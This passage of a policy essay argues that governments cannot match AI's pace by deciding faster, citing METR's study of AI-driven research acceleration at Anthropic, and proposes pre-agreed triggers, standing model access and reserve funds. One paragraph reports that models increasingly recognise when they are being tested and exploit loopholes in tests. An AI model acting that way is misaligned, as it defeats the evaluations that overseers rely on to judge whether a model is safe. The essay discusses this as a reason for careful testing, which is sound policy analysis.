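The window could shrink if AI accelerates its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

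Forecasters disagree about what comes next. Lifland and his co-authors now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses METR's finding that nothing had yet held back the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also moves his forecast for full automation of AI research earlier, but considers an explosive increase in capability "far from inevitable", since researchers may run short of computing power for experiments.

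If D fell from four months to two, growth during a 60-day delay would rise from 1.4-fold to twofold, and growth during a two-year budget cycle would rise from 64-fold to 4,096-fold. The 4,096-fold figure is useless as a forecast. But at anything like that pace, shortening the budget cycle by a few weeks would achieve nothing, and a government would need a way to act outside it.

### The costs of haste

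A government that tries to keep up with AI by deciding everything faster will make more mistakes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed. The Army's augmented-reality headsets went into storage after a hurried purchase, and the Commerce Department's suspension of Mythos 5 cut off parts of the NSA from the model. If a law written in 2025 had applied to models with a time horizon above 16 hours, by May 2026 nobody could have reliably measured which models it covered.

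Testing is a poor place to save time. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a rushed tester may approve a dangerous model. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, partly because people check suspicious results by hand. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8 per cent in two weeks. Skipping the checks would save very little time compared with the months that governments lose to budgets and contracts.

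### Preparing before the danger appears

If governments do more of the work in advance, they do not have to improve as fast as AI does. They can agree on what will trigger an action, keep regular access to unreleased models, and hold money in reserve.

Safety researchers call the first of these an "if-then" commitment. If a model passes a defined test, named officials take a defined step, without first arguing over whether to act and who is in charge. In Washington, 116 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the deadline for the testing framework, long enough for task length to almost double. If officials had agreed on such a commitment in 2025, they could have saved much of that time.

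Anthropic's experience shows that a good trigger is difficult to write. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted version, thought the company had already crossed it. Although the threshold was defined in writing, Anthropic still held most of the evidence and made the official judgement.

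A better trigger would be an event that the government's own testers can observe. No model had broken into Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, until the later copy of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. Ministers could have agreed beforehand to warn hospitals and power companies and release money for repairs after the first success. Cooling Tower has no active defenders, so breaking into it does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded network, and the first steps should be inexpensive and easy to reverse.

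Standing access to models gives officials earlier notice, which shortens the delay that matters to the public. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, 47 days before they appeared. If officials had the same notice and started a 60-day process at once, only 13 days would remain when the model came out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also illustrates the value of having tests ready, because the institute had been building harder ones since 2023. However, early access can be limited. METR worked on Mythos 5.2 mainly through the customer interface and learned far more from its later study inside Anthropic. Companies can also withdraw access, as AISI found in September.

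Reserve funds matter most because the budget is the longest wait. Officials who have just missed a budget request wait about 21 months for new money, and at a four-month doubling time task length grows 38-fold in that period. Urgent military requests approved in 2010 waited a median of one month for existing funds, during which task length would grow about 1.2-fold. Even with a flexible budget, JIEDDO, the roadside-bomb organisation, took a median of ten months to fund an approved project, long enough for nearly sixfold growth, and it skipped many of its own checks. Congress could limit both problems by tying an AI reserve to agreed triggers, so that officials could spend it quickly once a model passed a defined test and could not spend it on anything else.
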